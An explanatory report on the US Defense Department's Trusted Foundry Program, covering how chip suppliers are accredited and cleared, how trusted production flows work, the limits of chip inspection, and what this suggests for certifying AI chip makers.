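# The US Trusted Foundry Program: accrediting suppliers of sensitive chips, and what it shows about certifying AI chip manufacturers

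## What is the Trusted Foundry Program, and what was it meant to prevent?

The US Defense Department uses the Trusted Foundry Program to obtain custom computer chips for its most sensitive weapons, intelligence and communications systems. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Since the early 2000s, the program has guaranteed government users access to one manufacturer's foundry services, first IBM's and, since 2015, GlobalFoundries'. It also covers other companies that the department has vetted to design, manufacture, package or test sensitive chips. *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (Glum, 2024) puts the number of approved suppliers at 81.

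The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), part of the Defense Department, manages the program and accredits the suppliers. Its Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) runs the contracts that give government users access to chip manufacturing.

The program assumes that inspecting finished chips can't reliably reveal tampering. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015), Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer whose laboratory examines chips for tampering, asked members to think about finding 1,000 malicious transistors among the 20 billion in the largest commercial chip of the day. With hundreds of thousands of chips in use across the military, he added, "we can't really test our way out of this problem." The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), written by a task force of outside advisers, had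 already concluded that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering (taking a finished chip apart to recover its circuit) could reliably reveal an unwanted alteration. A buyer who can't check the chip can instead check everyone who handles it. A government that wanted to certify AI chip makers would face the same difficulty, so the program is of some interest outside defense.

### From design to delivery

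DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists eight services for which a company can be accredited: design, aggregation, brokerage, mask manufacturing, foundry work, post-processing, packaging and assembly, and testing. Together they cover a custom chip's path from design to delivery, and an adversary has different opportunities at different stages.

In the first stage, design, engineers describe what the circuit should do, and software turns the description into a layout of transistors and wires, often including ready-made blocks licensed from other firms. The resulting files specify the exact geometry of every layer of the chip. An adversary inside the design house, or inside a firm that supplied one of the blocks, could add a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to the circuitry, such as a hidden function that waits for a trigger. Design is the best stage for a precise attack because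 the people working on it know what each part of the circuit is for. They can also copy the files.

Military orders are often tiny by commercial standards, so an aggregator may combine several customers' designs on a single wafer so that the customers can share the cost. This is called a multi-project wafer run. It saves money, but it puts many sensitive designs in the aggregator's office at once.

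The mask maker then turns the layout into masks, the patterned plates through which the foundry projects light to print each layer. A change to a mask appears on every chip the foundry prints from it. The masks carry the full geometry of the chip, so a thief at this stage gets nearly as much as one at the design house.

At the foundry, machines print, etch and deposit the layers one after another. Someone there could swap a mask, or run extra wafers and keep them. They could also do harm without adding any circuitry. The Defense Science Board warned that small shifts in manufacturing settings or line spacing could drastically shorten a chip's life. A chip sabotaged this way could work perfectly when delivered and fail years later in the field, where the failure would look like ordinary wear.

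Post-processing covers further work on the finished wafer, such as thinning it or adding the solder bumps that will connect each chip to its package. The packager mounts the separated chips in protective cases. Once a case is closed, nobody can see what is inside without destroying or X-raying it, so a packager could substitute a different chip or add a second one. Testers compare the chip's responses with the expected ones, so they need to know a good deal about how it should behave. A dishonest tester could leak that knowledge, pass bad chips, or let rejected chips reach the market.

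Finally, brokers arrange orders and may handle the goods. The risk here is mostly that someone will substitute another part for the genuine one. Hamilton told the House Armed Services Committee of growing concern about clones, unauthorized remanufactured copies of real parts, which could contain something malicious and tended to be of very poor quality in any case.

A trusted flow is a production route in which an accredited supplier carries out every step. Every step must be covered because an honest foundry will still manufacture a Trojan that arrived in the design files. A trusted flow ends when the chip is delivered, so accrediting chip suppliers does not prevent later attacks. The Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to Congress, notes that attacks can also occur when a contractor builds the chip into a larger system.

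### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Glum, a board member of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, says the Pentagon wants three things from its chip supply. Integrity means that a chip does what its designers intended and that nobody has covertly added a kill switch, a backdoor or a way to capture data. Confidentiality means that adversaries can't learn enough from the chip to copy or defeat the system around it. Even the fact that a weapon uses a certain type of chip may be worth hiding. Accessibility, Glum's term for what officials also call assured supply or availability, means that the military can get the chips it needs when it needs them.

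The integrity threat gets most of the attention, but some attacks are much harder than others. At the 2015 hearing, Representative Jackie Speier described a hypothetical naval blockade in the South China Sea in which every monitor on a ship's bridge went dark because the Chinese army had planted a kill switch in the radar five years before. When the chair asked what someone could do with a single transistor, Hamilton answered that a targeted kill switch would take a lot of information about the design, whereas causing random failures would take very little, and a single bad transistor might be enough to disable the chip. Confidentiality is therefore the best defense against the targeted attack, the one that worries people most, because an adversary who has never seen the design will struggle to hide a sophisticated change in it.

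Availability is a separate problem, because supply can fail even when no one intends harm. The Defense Science Board called chips "trusted" if users could expect them to perform properly and be free of compromise, and called supplies "assured" if manufacturers could keep producing them for as long as the weapon was in service. In September 1999 an earthquake stopped every chip factory in Hsinchu, the center of Taiwan's chip industry. Production resumed within weeks, but the Board judged that a worse earthquake would have set off a worldwide scramble for capacity lasting years, in which the Pentagon would have had little leverage. The Board also worried about a war over Taiwan and about foreign governments refusing to sell, as Japan had done in the late 1980s when it denied American chipmakers its most advanced manufacturing tools.

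The Pentagon's weak position as a customer made all of this worse. The Board roughly estimated that the military's share of the chip market had dropped from 7 percent in the 1970s to 1 or 2 percent. Commercial factories make their money on volume, and Glum writes that suppliers delay or fail to fill defense orders because the orders are so small. Weapons also stay in service far longer than commercial chips stay in production.

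DMEA's official definition of "trusted" covers all three aims, but it does so in a particular way. Trust, on DMEA's account, is confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" that design, make and distribute critical components. A trusted source then has four duties:

- to provide an assured chain of custody, the record of who held a design, mask, wafer or chip at each moment, for classified and unclassified chips alike;
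- to ensure that there are no reasonable threats of disruption to supply;
- to prevent tampering with the chips, whether intentional or not;
- to protect the chips from reverse engineering, from exposure of what they do and from attempts to find their weaknesses.

The duty to maintain supply is harder to assess than the rest. An examiner can inspect locks, records and staff to judge whether a company will guard a design, but that inspection gives much less evidence of whether the company will still want to run the factory in ten years.

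The word "trusted" is also used in two senses. DMEA's definition concerns the people who make the chip. A newer Department of Defense policy document, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), applies the word to the chip itself, defining "trusted microelectronics" as chips that work as intended and have no exploitable vulnerabilities. A chip can meet the first definition but not the second, for instance when honest and well-guarded engineers make a mistake.

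### Which chips the rule covers

The program's central rule applies only to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one particular use. These are a small part of what the military buys. The Department of Defense's 2014 report put them at under 2 percent of the microcircuits the department acquired. A Department of Defense (2014) briefing from October of that year put them at about 10 percent of "logic-bearing" chips. Both figures are approximate, but they are compatible if most of the chips in a weapon are simpler parts. The Defense Science Board cited an estimate of $300–400 million a year for military ASICs in the early 2000s, and thought even this was probably too high. The Board also estimated that the Pentagon was generating at least 50 to 60 new critical part types a year.

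Most of the rest are commercial off-the-shelf chips, standard products that anyone can buy. The argument for worrying less about them is that a saboteur at a factory making millions of identical memory chips doesn't know which ones will end up in a missile, whereas an order for a few hundred custom radar processors reveals what they are for. The Defense Science Board accepted this argument only in part, because it depends on keeping the destination secret, and even secrecy may not fully protect the chips.

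Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) fall between commercial and custom chips. An FPGA is a standard chip whose function the customer loads after manufacture, and defense contractors often use one as a cheaper substitute for an ASIC. It leaves the factory as a commercial product, but officials acknowledged in the 2014 report that it in effect becomes a custom chip once someone mounts it on a circuit board and loads the military design. They advised programs to use security-cleared people and sites for the mounting and loading, although the silicon came from factories abroad.

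The rule is in Instruction 5200.44, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. Interim guidance from January 2004 had already sought to make systems in the top category of importance use only trusted foundry services for their custom chips, according to *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* (2011), a page from DAU, the Pentagon's training university for procurement staff. The 2012 instruction extended the requirement from foundry services to chip-related products and services in general. For "applicable systems", contractors had to buy these from a DMEA-accredited supplier whenever the chip was custom-designed, custom-manufactured or tailored for a specific military use.

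DMEA's web page still quotes the 2012 wording, which is out of date. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), took effect on February 16, 2024, replacing the earlier one. CSIAC's official *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* lists no later revision through August 2026.

The 2024 text keeps the basic requirement. Its "applicable systems" include national security systems, systems where a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact, and others that officials judge critical to military or intelligence missions. It names nuclear command and control, missile defense and protected satellite communications. It also adds a written exception. When no trusted supplier is available, the head of the military service or agency concerned can approve a custom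 chip from elsewhere after considering the risks and possible countermeasures. Glum mentions that the Office of the Secretary of Defense could already grant waivers, so the practice probably predates the written exception. The exception makes the requirement much weaker than it looks for chips that no accredited company can make.

The 2025 policy document likewise directs the services and agencies to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available". For their chip needs in general, it lists accreditation alongside two other options: evidence about the chip itself, and risk-based methods that the head of the service or agency has approved.

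### Origins, from the government's own factory to 2007

The government earlier dealt with this problem by owning the factory. Around 1990 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, set up a chip plant at Fort Meade, Maryland, according to PCB007 Magazine's *Defense Speak Interpreted*. Glum describes what is almost certainly the same plant, saying that the chipmaker National Semiconductor ran it on secured federal property and that it handled only government work.

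The NSA plant was close to ideal for secrecy, but it was financially unsustainable because a chip factory needs new equipment every few years to keep up, and this one had no commercial customers to share the cost. In its 2005 report, the Defense Science Board judged the plant obsolete or otherwise inadequate and noted that keeping it near the state of the art was considered prohibitively expensive. A new full-scale plant then cost nearly $3 billion. The government had a second facility at Sandia, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, but the Board thought it poorly suited to the variety and volume of chips the military needed.

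So the Pentagon turned to IBM, which was already paying for new equipment out of commercial sales. On October 10, 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a "Defense Trusted Integrated Circuit Strategy", which included finding facilities that could qualify as trusted sources for ASICs. Follow-up memos came in January 2004. A pilot program with the NSA led to the creation of TAPO, then an NSA office, and to a contract with IBM for advanced chips made under security controls.

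Accounts differ on when the program began. Kristen Baldwin, a senior Pentagon engineering official, told the House committee in 2015 that the trusted foundry had served since 2003. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, dated the program to 2004 in its written testimony for the same hearing, *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015). Glum also gives 2004. Some people probably count from the Wolfowitz memo and others from the measures that put it into effect.

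The Defense Science Board issued its warning in February 2005, after the IBM contract was in place. It called the arrangement a good start for immediate needs but considered foundry agreements "only a temporary measure". The Board saw the industry moving offshore for reasons that a purchase agreement couldn't address, especially foreign tax breaks and subsidies. Of the 16 most advanced wafer plants expected in the United States by the end of 2005, most made only memory or microprocessors. The Board thought that one plant could certainly make trusted chips for the Pentagon, and that at most three could.

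A trusted foundry also didn't cover the other steps in producing a chip. According to Mak, the Pentagon began to expand the program in 2006, when DMEA finalized criteria for accrediting other suppliers, including factories that made older kinds of chips. Glum dates the expansion to around 2007 and says it was an attempt to build a network of vetted companies in design, fabrication, assembly and testing.

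### Two programs under one name

From then on, "Trusted Foundry Program" meant two things that are often confused. The first is the guaranteed-access contract, under which the government pays a manufacturer to make small batches for military users in a busy commercial factory. The second is the network of accredited suppliers. The government examines each company and puts it on a list, and the company pays for its own security infrastructure. Accreditation doesn't oblige a company to sell to anyone, and the Department of Defense warned in 2014 that even a willing supplier might not use a trusted flow unless the customer's contract required it.

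IBM was in both groups, which helped blur the line between them, as did inconsistent naming. Mak says the expanded program became the "trusted supplier program", but Glum and DMEA still use "Trusted Foundry" for the whole program, though Glum concedes that the label is a misnomer. Management was also split between DMEA, which handled accreditation, and the NSA's TAPO, which managed the IBM contract until DMEA took over TAPO's responsibilities in 2016.

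In a 2014 report, the Pentagon credited the accreditation program with "guaranteed access to leading edge trusted microelectronics services", but only the IBM contract provided that access. Mak counted 63 accredited suppliers besides IBM in August 2014, 15 of them able to manufacture chips, and none offered leading-edge technology that met the Pentagon's needs. The program could keep accrediting companies and still leave the military dependent on one company for its most advanced custom chips.

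## How does a supplier become accredited?

DMEA accredits individual sites for particular services, not whole companies or chips. Mercury Systems, a defense electronics firm, counts as two suppliers, with a site in Chelmsford, Massachusetts, accredited for design and another in Phoenix, Arizona, accredited for brokerage, packaging and testing. Mercury presented the two as one supply chain in Global Military Communications' *US Department of Defense Expands Mercury Systems Trusted Supplier Accreditation* (2017), but neither site's accreditation covers the other's work.

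According to PCB007 Magazine, DMEA audits the supplier's procedures, while the Defense Security Service (DSS) examines the building and its security. In 2019 DSS also took on the vetting of individuals and became the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). DCSA oversees thousands of defense contractors of every kind, so it deals with a chip supplier much as it does with a shipbuilder or a software firm, and it leaves questions specific to chips to DMEA.

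### Sponsorship and clearance

The company applies to DMEA for accreditation of the services it wants to offer from a given site. To meet the security requirements, it needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that a company site may handle classified information. The term confuses newcomers because it sounds like approval of a building, according to MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), a review of defense security rules by a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. The clearance is mostly a judgment about whether the company can have access to secrets, and storing classified material on the premises requires separate permission. MITRE found one company that already held the equivalent approval from an intelligence agency but went through the whole process again because it didn't recognize the Pentagon's name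 for it.

DSS's *Field Operations* calls sponsorship "the very first step" in this process. The sponsor must be a government contracting office or another company that already has a clearance. The company being sponsored must also need access to classified information, which the sponsor usually demonstrates with a contract form describing the classified part of the work.

MITRE's interviewees complained that this is circular, because a company needs a clearance to bid on classified work but can't show that it needs one until it has such work. Contracting offices could solve this by issuing the form when they invite bids, but they rarely do. Large contractors can sponsor smaller ones, though some small firms told MITRE that this meant accepting lower profit margins and gave the sponsor a chance to see their proprietary information.

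Suppliers sign cooperative research and development agreements with DMEA. The Department of Defense explained in 2014 that these agreements serve to sponsor clearances, so a chip company can presumably get a clearance before it has won any classified orders. The agreements also let DMEA acquire a supplier's intellectual property and production processes. If the supplier drops a product, the military can then have more made as needed instead of having to buy a lifetime's stock. This is useful for weapons that stay in service for decades, but a commercial chipmaker may be reluctant to share its manufacturing processes.

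Once DSS accepted the sponsor's letter, it sent the company a package of forms. DSS's *Welcome Packet* (2014) told companies to put their key managers through personnel clearance and to appoint an employee who was a US citizen as facility security officer. Current rules require at least three named officials: a senior manager, the security officer and someone responsible for insider threats. None of them has to know anything about computer security. MITRE considers this a serious gap and wants a cybersecurity manager added to the required officials.

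An inspector from the security agency then arranges a visit to find out what the business does, who owns it and how it operates. Companies that MITRE interviewed said the results depended too much on the inspector. Some inspectors wanted printed training certificates in binders, while others accepted digital records. One interviewee described the differences between regions as "Same facts, different outcomes." A rocket launch company said officials had told it to build separate launchpads for government and commercial payloads. These complaints come from the companies being inspected, and some interviewees praised the agency. Still, a general security inspector may well miss a weakness specific to chipmaking, which is one reason for DMEA to do its own audit.

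### Foreign owners

Every company seeking a clearance must go through a review of "foreign ownership, control or influence". The company fills in a form about its foreign investors, suppliers, contracts and other ties, and the security agency decides whether these relationships could give a foreign interest too much power over it. Foreign ownership doesn't automatically disqualify a company. An expert told MITRE that about 3 percent of the roughly 10,000 cleared entities operate under measures to contain foreign influence.

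The measures depend on how much power the foreign owner has. If its stake is small, a formal resolution by the company's board may be enough. If a foreign parent effectively controls a US subsidiary, the usual arrangement is a special security agreement. The parent keeps its shares and may have representatives on the subsidiary's board, but the board must also include outside directors who are US citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company. A security committee of cleared directors and managers oversees the classified work and keeps the parent's people away from it. A proxy agreement is stricter. US citizens exercise the parent's voting rights, and the parent keeps little except the financial benefits of ownership.

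The American arm of BAE Systems, one of the largest US defense contractors, works under a special security agreement with its British parent. GlobalFoundries also needed a security agreement to take over IBM's plants, because its owner was in Abu Dhabi. DMEA has even accredited sites abroad. In 2016 its suppliers included an IBM packaging plant in Quebec and a Silanna chip factory in Sydney.

Keeping parent and subsidiary apart takes a lot of paperwork. The subsidiary needs a plan for monitoring and filtering its email with the parent, and another covering every service the two share. The second plan typically takes six months to write. Companies told MITRE that they needed official approval to link to the parent's website or hold a joint marketing event. One company waited more than a year for its final agreement, and under the temporary terms it couldn't deal with its parent to obtain commercial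 technology.

That last restriction could be particularly awkward for a chipmaker, because a foreign company's US factory usually depends on its parent for manufacturing recipes, engineers and software. Sharply limiting contact could stop the factory from working properly. If the agreement allowed all of this contact, it would have to rely on other safeguards to protect military designs.

### Time and money

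MITRE's study has the most detailed recent evidence on how long clearance takes. One large contractor that already had clearances elsewhere calculated that getting one for a new site took a little over seven months on average after it submitted the paperwork, and ranged from 1 to 17 months. Government officials told MITRE that more than half of companies' first submissions contained mistakes or omissions. Companies didn't dispute this, but they said reviewers pointed out errors a few at a time, so a package could go back and forth repeatedly.

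Foreign ties slow accreditation further. The ownership form takes an average of 138 hours to complete, though interviewees' answers ranged from 3 to 300 hours depending on how much the company had to disclose. The review takes an average of 40 weeks from submission to final approval, but three interviewees reported about two years. For a new entrant with foreign ownership, it can take up to three years to get from application to clearance.

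These numbers are rough. MITRE says its findings are based on 6,734 companies, but it collected the data from 105 organizations. Nearly all the other companies were members or clients of trade groups and security firms among those 105. The evidence on foreign ownership came from 21 companies and individuals, and the seven-month average came from a single company. MITRE was also studying defense contractors generally, so its figures aren't specific to chipmakers. DMEA's audit is in addition to the clearance, although the two could overlap. DMEA doesn't say on its public page how long the audit usually takes.

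The cost of accreditation is less clear. Suppliers pay for their security infrastructure, the research agreements with DMEA, and the staff and data collection needed to run a trusted operation, but the Department of Defense's 2014 report didn't put a price on any of this. As a rough guide to the cost of one specialist, MITRE gives a salary range of $119,000 to $164,000 for a full-time information security manager. Companies with foreign owners also pay outside directors and, often, specialist lawyers. A small design house with one or two military customers can't spread these costs over many programs, as a large contractor can.

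### DMEA's audit and the certificate

DMEA's public page refers to "established accreditation criteria" without setting them out. There is an outline in a conference talk, Chesebrough (2024), in *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*. Dave Chesebrough's firm handles outreach for the program under contract, so he is selling it to some extent, but his list of what a supplier must have is useful:

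- **Cleared premises and staff.** This is the part that the security agency examines.
- **Quality and configuration management.** Configuration management means controlling which version of a design file, mask or machine recipe is in use, and who approved each change. Without it, someone could pass off a malicious alteration as a routine revision.
- **A chain-of-custody plan, with procedures and records.**
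- **Process controls.** These keep manufacturing within set limits, which should make it harder to shorten a chip's life by quietly changing the settings.
- **Internal and external audits.** The supplier has to check itself as well as submit to outside examination.

Some of the accreditation requirements are ordinary good practice in the chip industry. When Mercury announced its accreditation, it cited its existing certification under ISO 9001, a general quality-management standard, along with its vetted staff and secure buildings.

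The custody requirement is further from normal commercial practice. Chesebrough's earlier talk, *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), described records of how a supplier acquires, transfers, handles and disposes of materials and components. The supplier also logs movements of materials and people and uses "line-of-sight monitoring", which presumably means someone keeps sensitive items in view. Disposal matters because a rejected chip or an old mask still contains the design.

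If the site passes, DMEA awards a certificate. DMEA's *Accreditation of Trust* (2018), the certificate for BAE Systems Electronic Systems, places the site in Category 1A and links that category to Mission Assurance Category 1, the Pentagon's grade for systems whose integrity and availability matter most. The number in "1A" therefore seems to show how important the military system is, and the letter seems to show whether the supplier can do classified work. A lower category, 1B, covers only unclassified work. In 2016, it applied to the factory process that Jazz Semiconductor, an accredited broker in California, offered its customers.

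Category 1A is a security grade and does not measure how advanced the technology is. A factory making chips with features twenty years behind the leading edge can hold it. Recent recipients include SkyWater's packaging plant in Florida, according to the company, and a wafer factory in New York State, according to PCB007 Magazine's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024).

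BAE's certificate took effect on January 27, 2018, and came up for renewal two years later. A change of operator can also require a new accreditation, even if the building and most of the machines stay the same. SkyWater's Minnesota factory first earned accreditation in 2010 and had to earn it again when SkyWater was founded in 2017. The East Fishkill factory was accredited under GlobalFoundries, and onsemi obtained its own accreditation after taking it over.

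Between renewals, a supplier also has to keep its clearance up to date by reporting new managers, owners and sites. MITRE found that once a company submits a change, the government's reporting system blocks it from submitting another until officials have dealt with the first, which can take from a few days to more than a year. Some companies now save up their changes and send them together, so the government may not know who currently owns or runs a company it has cleared.

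A company can also lose its clearance for lack of business. In its training material, the government's security school says officials should terminate a company's clearance after 12 months without classified work or any attempt to win it. MITRE couldn't trace this limit to an authoritative rule, and inspectors apply it unevenly. The limit could be a problem for a chip supplier that gets a military order only every few years.

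### One chip through a trusted flow

DMEA's public page lists eight services, but Chesebrough counts nine because he treats mask data parsing separately from mask manufacturing. Parsing converts the designers' layout into the instructions that the mask-writing machine follows. This step needs protection because whoever does the parsing handles the complete layout and could change the design just before it reaches the mask.

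Aggregation and brokerage can both involve a middleman who deals with several other companies, but an aggregator does the technical work of preparing a shared wafer, while a broker organizes the purchase. Chesebrough's diagram of the process shows aggregation as a production step and hiring a broker as an alternative to hiring each supplier individually. A customer whose order fills its own wafers doesn't need an aggregator but might still want a broker.

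BAE's certificate covers five services at its site in Manassas, Virginia: design, aggregation, brokerage, packaging and assembly, and testing. Suppose a radar program wants a few hundred custom digital processors and BAE will design them. The table shows which steps the site could carry out and, for each of the others, gives an example of another supplier accredited at around that time.

| Step | Could BAE's Manassas site do it? | Possible supplier if not |
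|---|---|---|
| Design | Yes | |
| Aggregation, if the chip shares a wafer | Yes | |
| Mask data parsing and manufacturing | No | Photronics, Allen, Texas |
| Foundry | No | GlobalFoundries, Essex Junction, Vermont |
| Post-processing | No | GlobalFoundries, Essex Junction, Vermont |
| Packaging and assembly | Yes | |
| Testing | Yes | |

BAE would do the first and last steps itself but would have to send the design out for the ones in between. It had a separately accredited foundry in Nashua, New Hampshire, but that plant specialized in microwave chips and would be of little use for a digital processor. As an accredited broker, BAE could place the orders with Photronics and GlobalFoundries, so the radar program would only have to deal with one company. Broker accreditation covers only arranging the work, so the mask maker would still need its own accreditation.

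The radar program must first put the requirement in the contract. Instruction 5200.44 binds Pentagon offices but not their contractors, as Chesebrough said in a 2023 talk, so BAE and its suppliers have to follow a trusted flow only if their contracts require it. Many accredited suppliers also run commercial production, and buyers should explicitly request a trusted flow at every stage, according to a flowchart in *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2022). If the foundry order leaves this out, GlobalFoundries could process the wafers as a normal commercial job, and the chips wouldn't count as trusted even though every company involved was accredited.

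Now suppose the foundry work goes properly, but the accredited post-processing line is busy, so someone sends the wafers to an unaccredited shop to have solder bumps added. The wafers come back two weeks later, and BAE packages and tests them as planned. The chain has broken, because nobody under DMEA's system was responsible for the wafers during those two weeks. BAE's tests might catch a crude substitution or a damaged chip, but they can't reliably rule out a subtle alteration.

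An unaccredited mask maker would break the chain earlier and could do more damage, because the foundry might follow its trusted procedures perfectly and still print an altered design on every chip.

Accreditation also lasts only two years. A custom chip can easily take longer than that to go from early design to final delivery, especially if the first version needs corrections. The radar program therefore needs to check that each supplier's accreditation is still valid when the work reaches that supplier, not just when the parties sign the contract.

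### How many suppliers there are

The Department of Defense counted 62 accredited facilities on July 14, 2014. Mak reported 63 suppliers besides IBM that August, or 64 with IBM included. The total had reached 78 by October 2016, and PCB007 Magazine gave the same number in about 2020, possibly from an old list. Chesebrough reported 80 suppliers as of September 12, 2022, and 83 as of September 6, 2023. Glum gave a figure of 81 in 2024. Chen and Shen also reported 83 in *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms; Taiwan chipmakers seek indirect orders*.

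Chesebrough's 2023 total of 83 counts CAGE codes, which are identifiers the government assigns to contractors' locations. The codes belonged to 51 companies, three universities and four government organizations, so there were fewer separate organizations than the 83 "firms" in Chen and Shen's headline. Together, the 83 sites held 193 accreditations for individual services, or a little over two per site. In 2016 the list of accredited suppliers included DMEA's own site in California, which has a small chip factory, so the agency was judging its own operation.

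The program has grown since 2014, but not in chip manufacturing. Between July 2014 and September 2023, the number of facilities rose by a third from 62, while the number of foundries fell from 17 to 16.

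## What does accreditation prove about a chip?

At the 2015 House Armed Services Committee hearing, Representative Austin Scott noted that the Pentagon often has staff in the factories that build its weapons. He asked whether it did the same at the foundries, and whether anyone checked the chips on arrival. Kristen Baldwin answered no and explained accreditation instead, calling it "sort of a seal of approval". To accredit a supplier, DMEA checks that it can keep secrets, account for its goods and stop people from altering designs. This evidence about the supplier should make a tampered chip less likely, but DMEA can grant accreditation without opening a chip to inspect it.

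Accredited testers check the chips from a trusted flow. But the Department of Defense acknowledged in 2014 that conventional tests catch damaged packaging and crude counterfeits, not flaws deliberately hidden inside the chip.

Congress later asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to review the Pentagon's approach to chip security. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) gives the consensus of 27 experts from government, industry and universities. They concluded that the trusted foundry system mainly protects confidentiality, and that it "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice will ensure integrity.

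### Insiders, borrowed designs and lapses

An engineer with a clearance and permission to edit the layout could add a hardware Trojan and log it as a correction. The records would correctly show who changed the file and when, but the stated reason would be false. A second reviewer might notice, unless the reviewer was complicit or didn't understand that part of the circuit. Coleman's panel thought it reasonable to assume that cleared staff had not subverted manufacturing, but called this "impossible to prove".

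Designers rely on commercial software and on ready-made blocks from other firms, and problems in either can also lead honest engineers to deliver a bad chip. Examining the designers' premises reveals little about the software or the blocks. Glum includes suppliers of design tools among the accredited companies, though DMEA's eight services have no separate category for them.

The licensed blocks may be the bigger problem. The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), describes a presentation by Air Force investigators on third-party components embedded in larger products. The components' owners rarely hand over the design documents, so parts of unknown origin can perform critical jobs such as generating random numbers. Encryption keys depend on those numbers, and an adversary who can predict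 them may be able to read the encrypted traffic.

A supplier's practices could also slip between audits. DMEA reviews accreditations every year, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022). If a supplier stops logging its wafers properly a month after a review, its own internal audit may catch the problem, but DMEA might not learn of it for most of a year, and chips made in the meantime would still count as trusted.

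Custody records become useful once someone finds a bad chip. If a laboratory finds the same extra circuit in every chip of an order, the alteration was probably in the design files or on a mask, so investigators can start with the few people who handled those. If the circuit appears in only one batch of wafers, they would look first at the foundry. If only a few packaged chips are different, they would look at whoever packaged, tested or shipped them.

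This kind of tracing may be hopeless for an ordinary commercial part. Glum writes that some components and manufacturing steps are five to twenty tiers below the main contractor and can be impossible to track. The records probably also deter some insiders, who could be caught through them. But they can't reveal a Trojan that nobody has noticed, and a dishonest employee who keeps the records can falsify them.

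Coleman's panel rated the risk at each stage of a custom chip's life, taking existing protections into account:

| Stage | Risk of tampering | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the program |
| Checking the design | Medium to high | Depends on the program |
| Mask manufacturing | Medium to low | Low |
| Wafer manufacturing | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
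| Testing | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration and programming | High | Depends on the program |

The panel thought it would be extremely difficult to alter a leading-edge chip undetected at the mask or wafer stage. It complained that the Pentagon had nevertheless concentrated on these two stages and made minimal efforts at the riskier ones. This is a fair criticism of the guaranteed-access contract, which covers a foundry, but less fair to the wider network, since DMEA also accredits designers, packagers and testers. The panel's ratings are expert judgments, not counts of attacks, and they may not apply to older, less automated factories.

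### Why inspection can't replace accreditation

Hamilton's example is one malicious transistor in 20 million. He had brought to the hearing an older chip from a counterfeit investigation, which he thought had about a million transistors. The largest commercial chip of 2015 had roughly 20,000 times as many.

Testing a chip by running it won't reliably reveal a Trojan, because the Trojan can stay dormant. The Department of Defense warned in 2014 that a clever attacker makes a part perform exactly as intended until "the time of their choosing". If a Trojan activates only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

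The alternative is to examine the circuit itself. An examiner removes the chip's layers one by one, photographs each and compares the images with the intended layout. Electrical and thermal measurements can add clues. The Department of Defense said the most advanced forms of these techniques could detect malicious functions but took a lot of time, skill and equipment. A speaker from Hamilton's laboratory told the National Academies workshop that physical investigation was slow and expensive, and required both samples known to be good, called "golden units", and knowledge of the intended design.

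A golden unit can be hard to get. If someone altered the mask, every chip printed from it has the same alteration, so comparing those chips with each other won't reveal it. Measurements also vary between genuine chips, and the same speaker warned that some tests for counterfeits had produced false alarms.

Taking a chip apart also destroys it, so a laboratory can examine only a sample. Sampling works reasonably well against an altered mask, because every chip made from that mask has the alteration, but it works badly against substitution. If someone swaps 10 chips in an order of 300 and the laboratory takes 3 apart, the chance that it picks at least one of the swapped chips is only about 10 percent.

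Glum makes a practical argument for accreditation on similar grounds. Checking suppliers in advance lets a weapons program start manufacturing without waiting for a review of each part. He says such reviews could cause years of delay.

Still, inspection can be practical for a small number of very important chips. Hamilton said his laboratory had done such work for some customers for years, though only "on a limited basis". At the 2016 workshop, a Pentagon representative said that the NSA, having handed TAPO to DMEA, planned to rely on its testing and verification skills to make sure its own systems used trusted chips. Few buyers have the NSA's specialists or as strong a reason to pay for them.

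### The Joint Federated Assurance Center

The Pentagon gets chips examined mainly through the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of existing government laboratories. In December 2013, Congress required the Pentagon to set up such a federation for both hardware and software, and the center received its charter in February 2015. The core hardware laboratories belong to the Army, Navy, Air Force and NSA. Hamilton's laboratory, the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Crane Division in Indiana, leads the hardware group.

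The laboratories already had experience with the Navy's strategic weapons and the NSA's encryption systems. They can examine chips from any source, including commercial parts that accreditation doesn't cover. Hamilton told the House committee that Air Force investigators had given the laboratories suspicious parts for forensic analysis. He wanted more information from intelligence and law enforcement agencies, because the laboratories have to choose which chips are worth examining.

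A weapons program sends its request to a coordination center, which looks for a suitable laboratory. Each laboratory has its own chain of command and payment arrangements. The DoD Inspector General found that the laboratories didn't have enough capacity and that the Pentagon's director for microelectronics had no authority to decide whose request came first. A year later, Coleman's panel reported that many people didn't know the laboratories existed or what they could do, and that the center lacked the resources to assess components for weapons programs. It also thought the national security community as a whole lacked the tools and staff to deal comprehensively with leading-edge chips.

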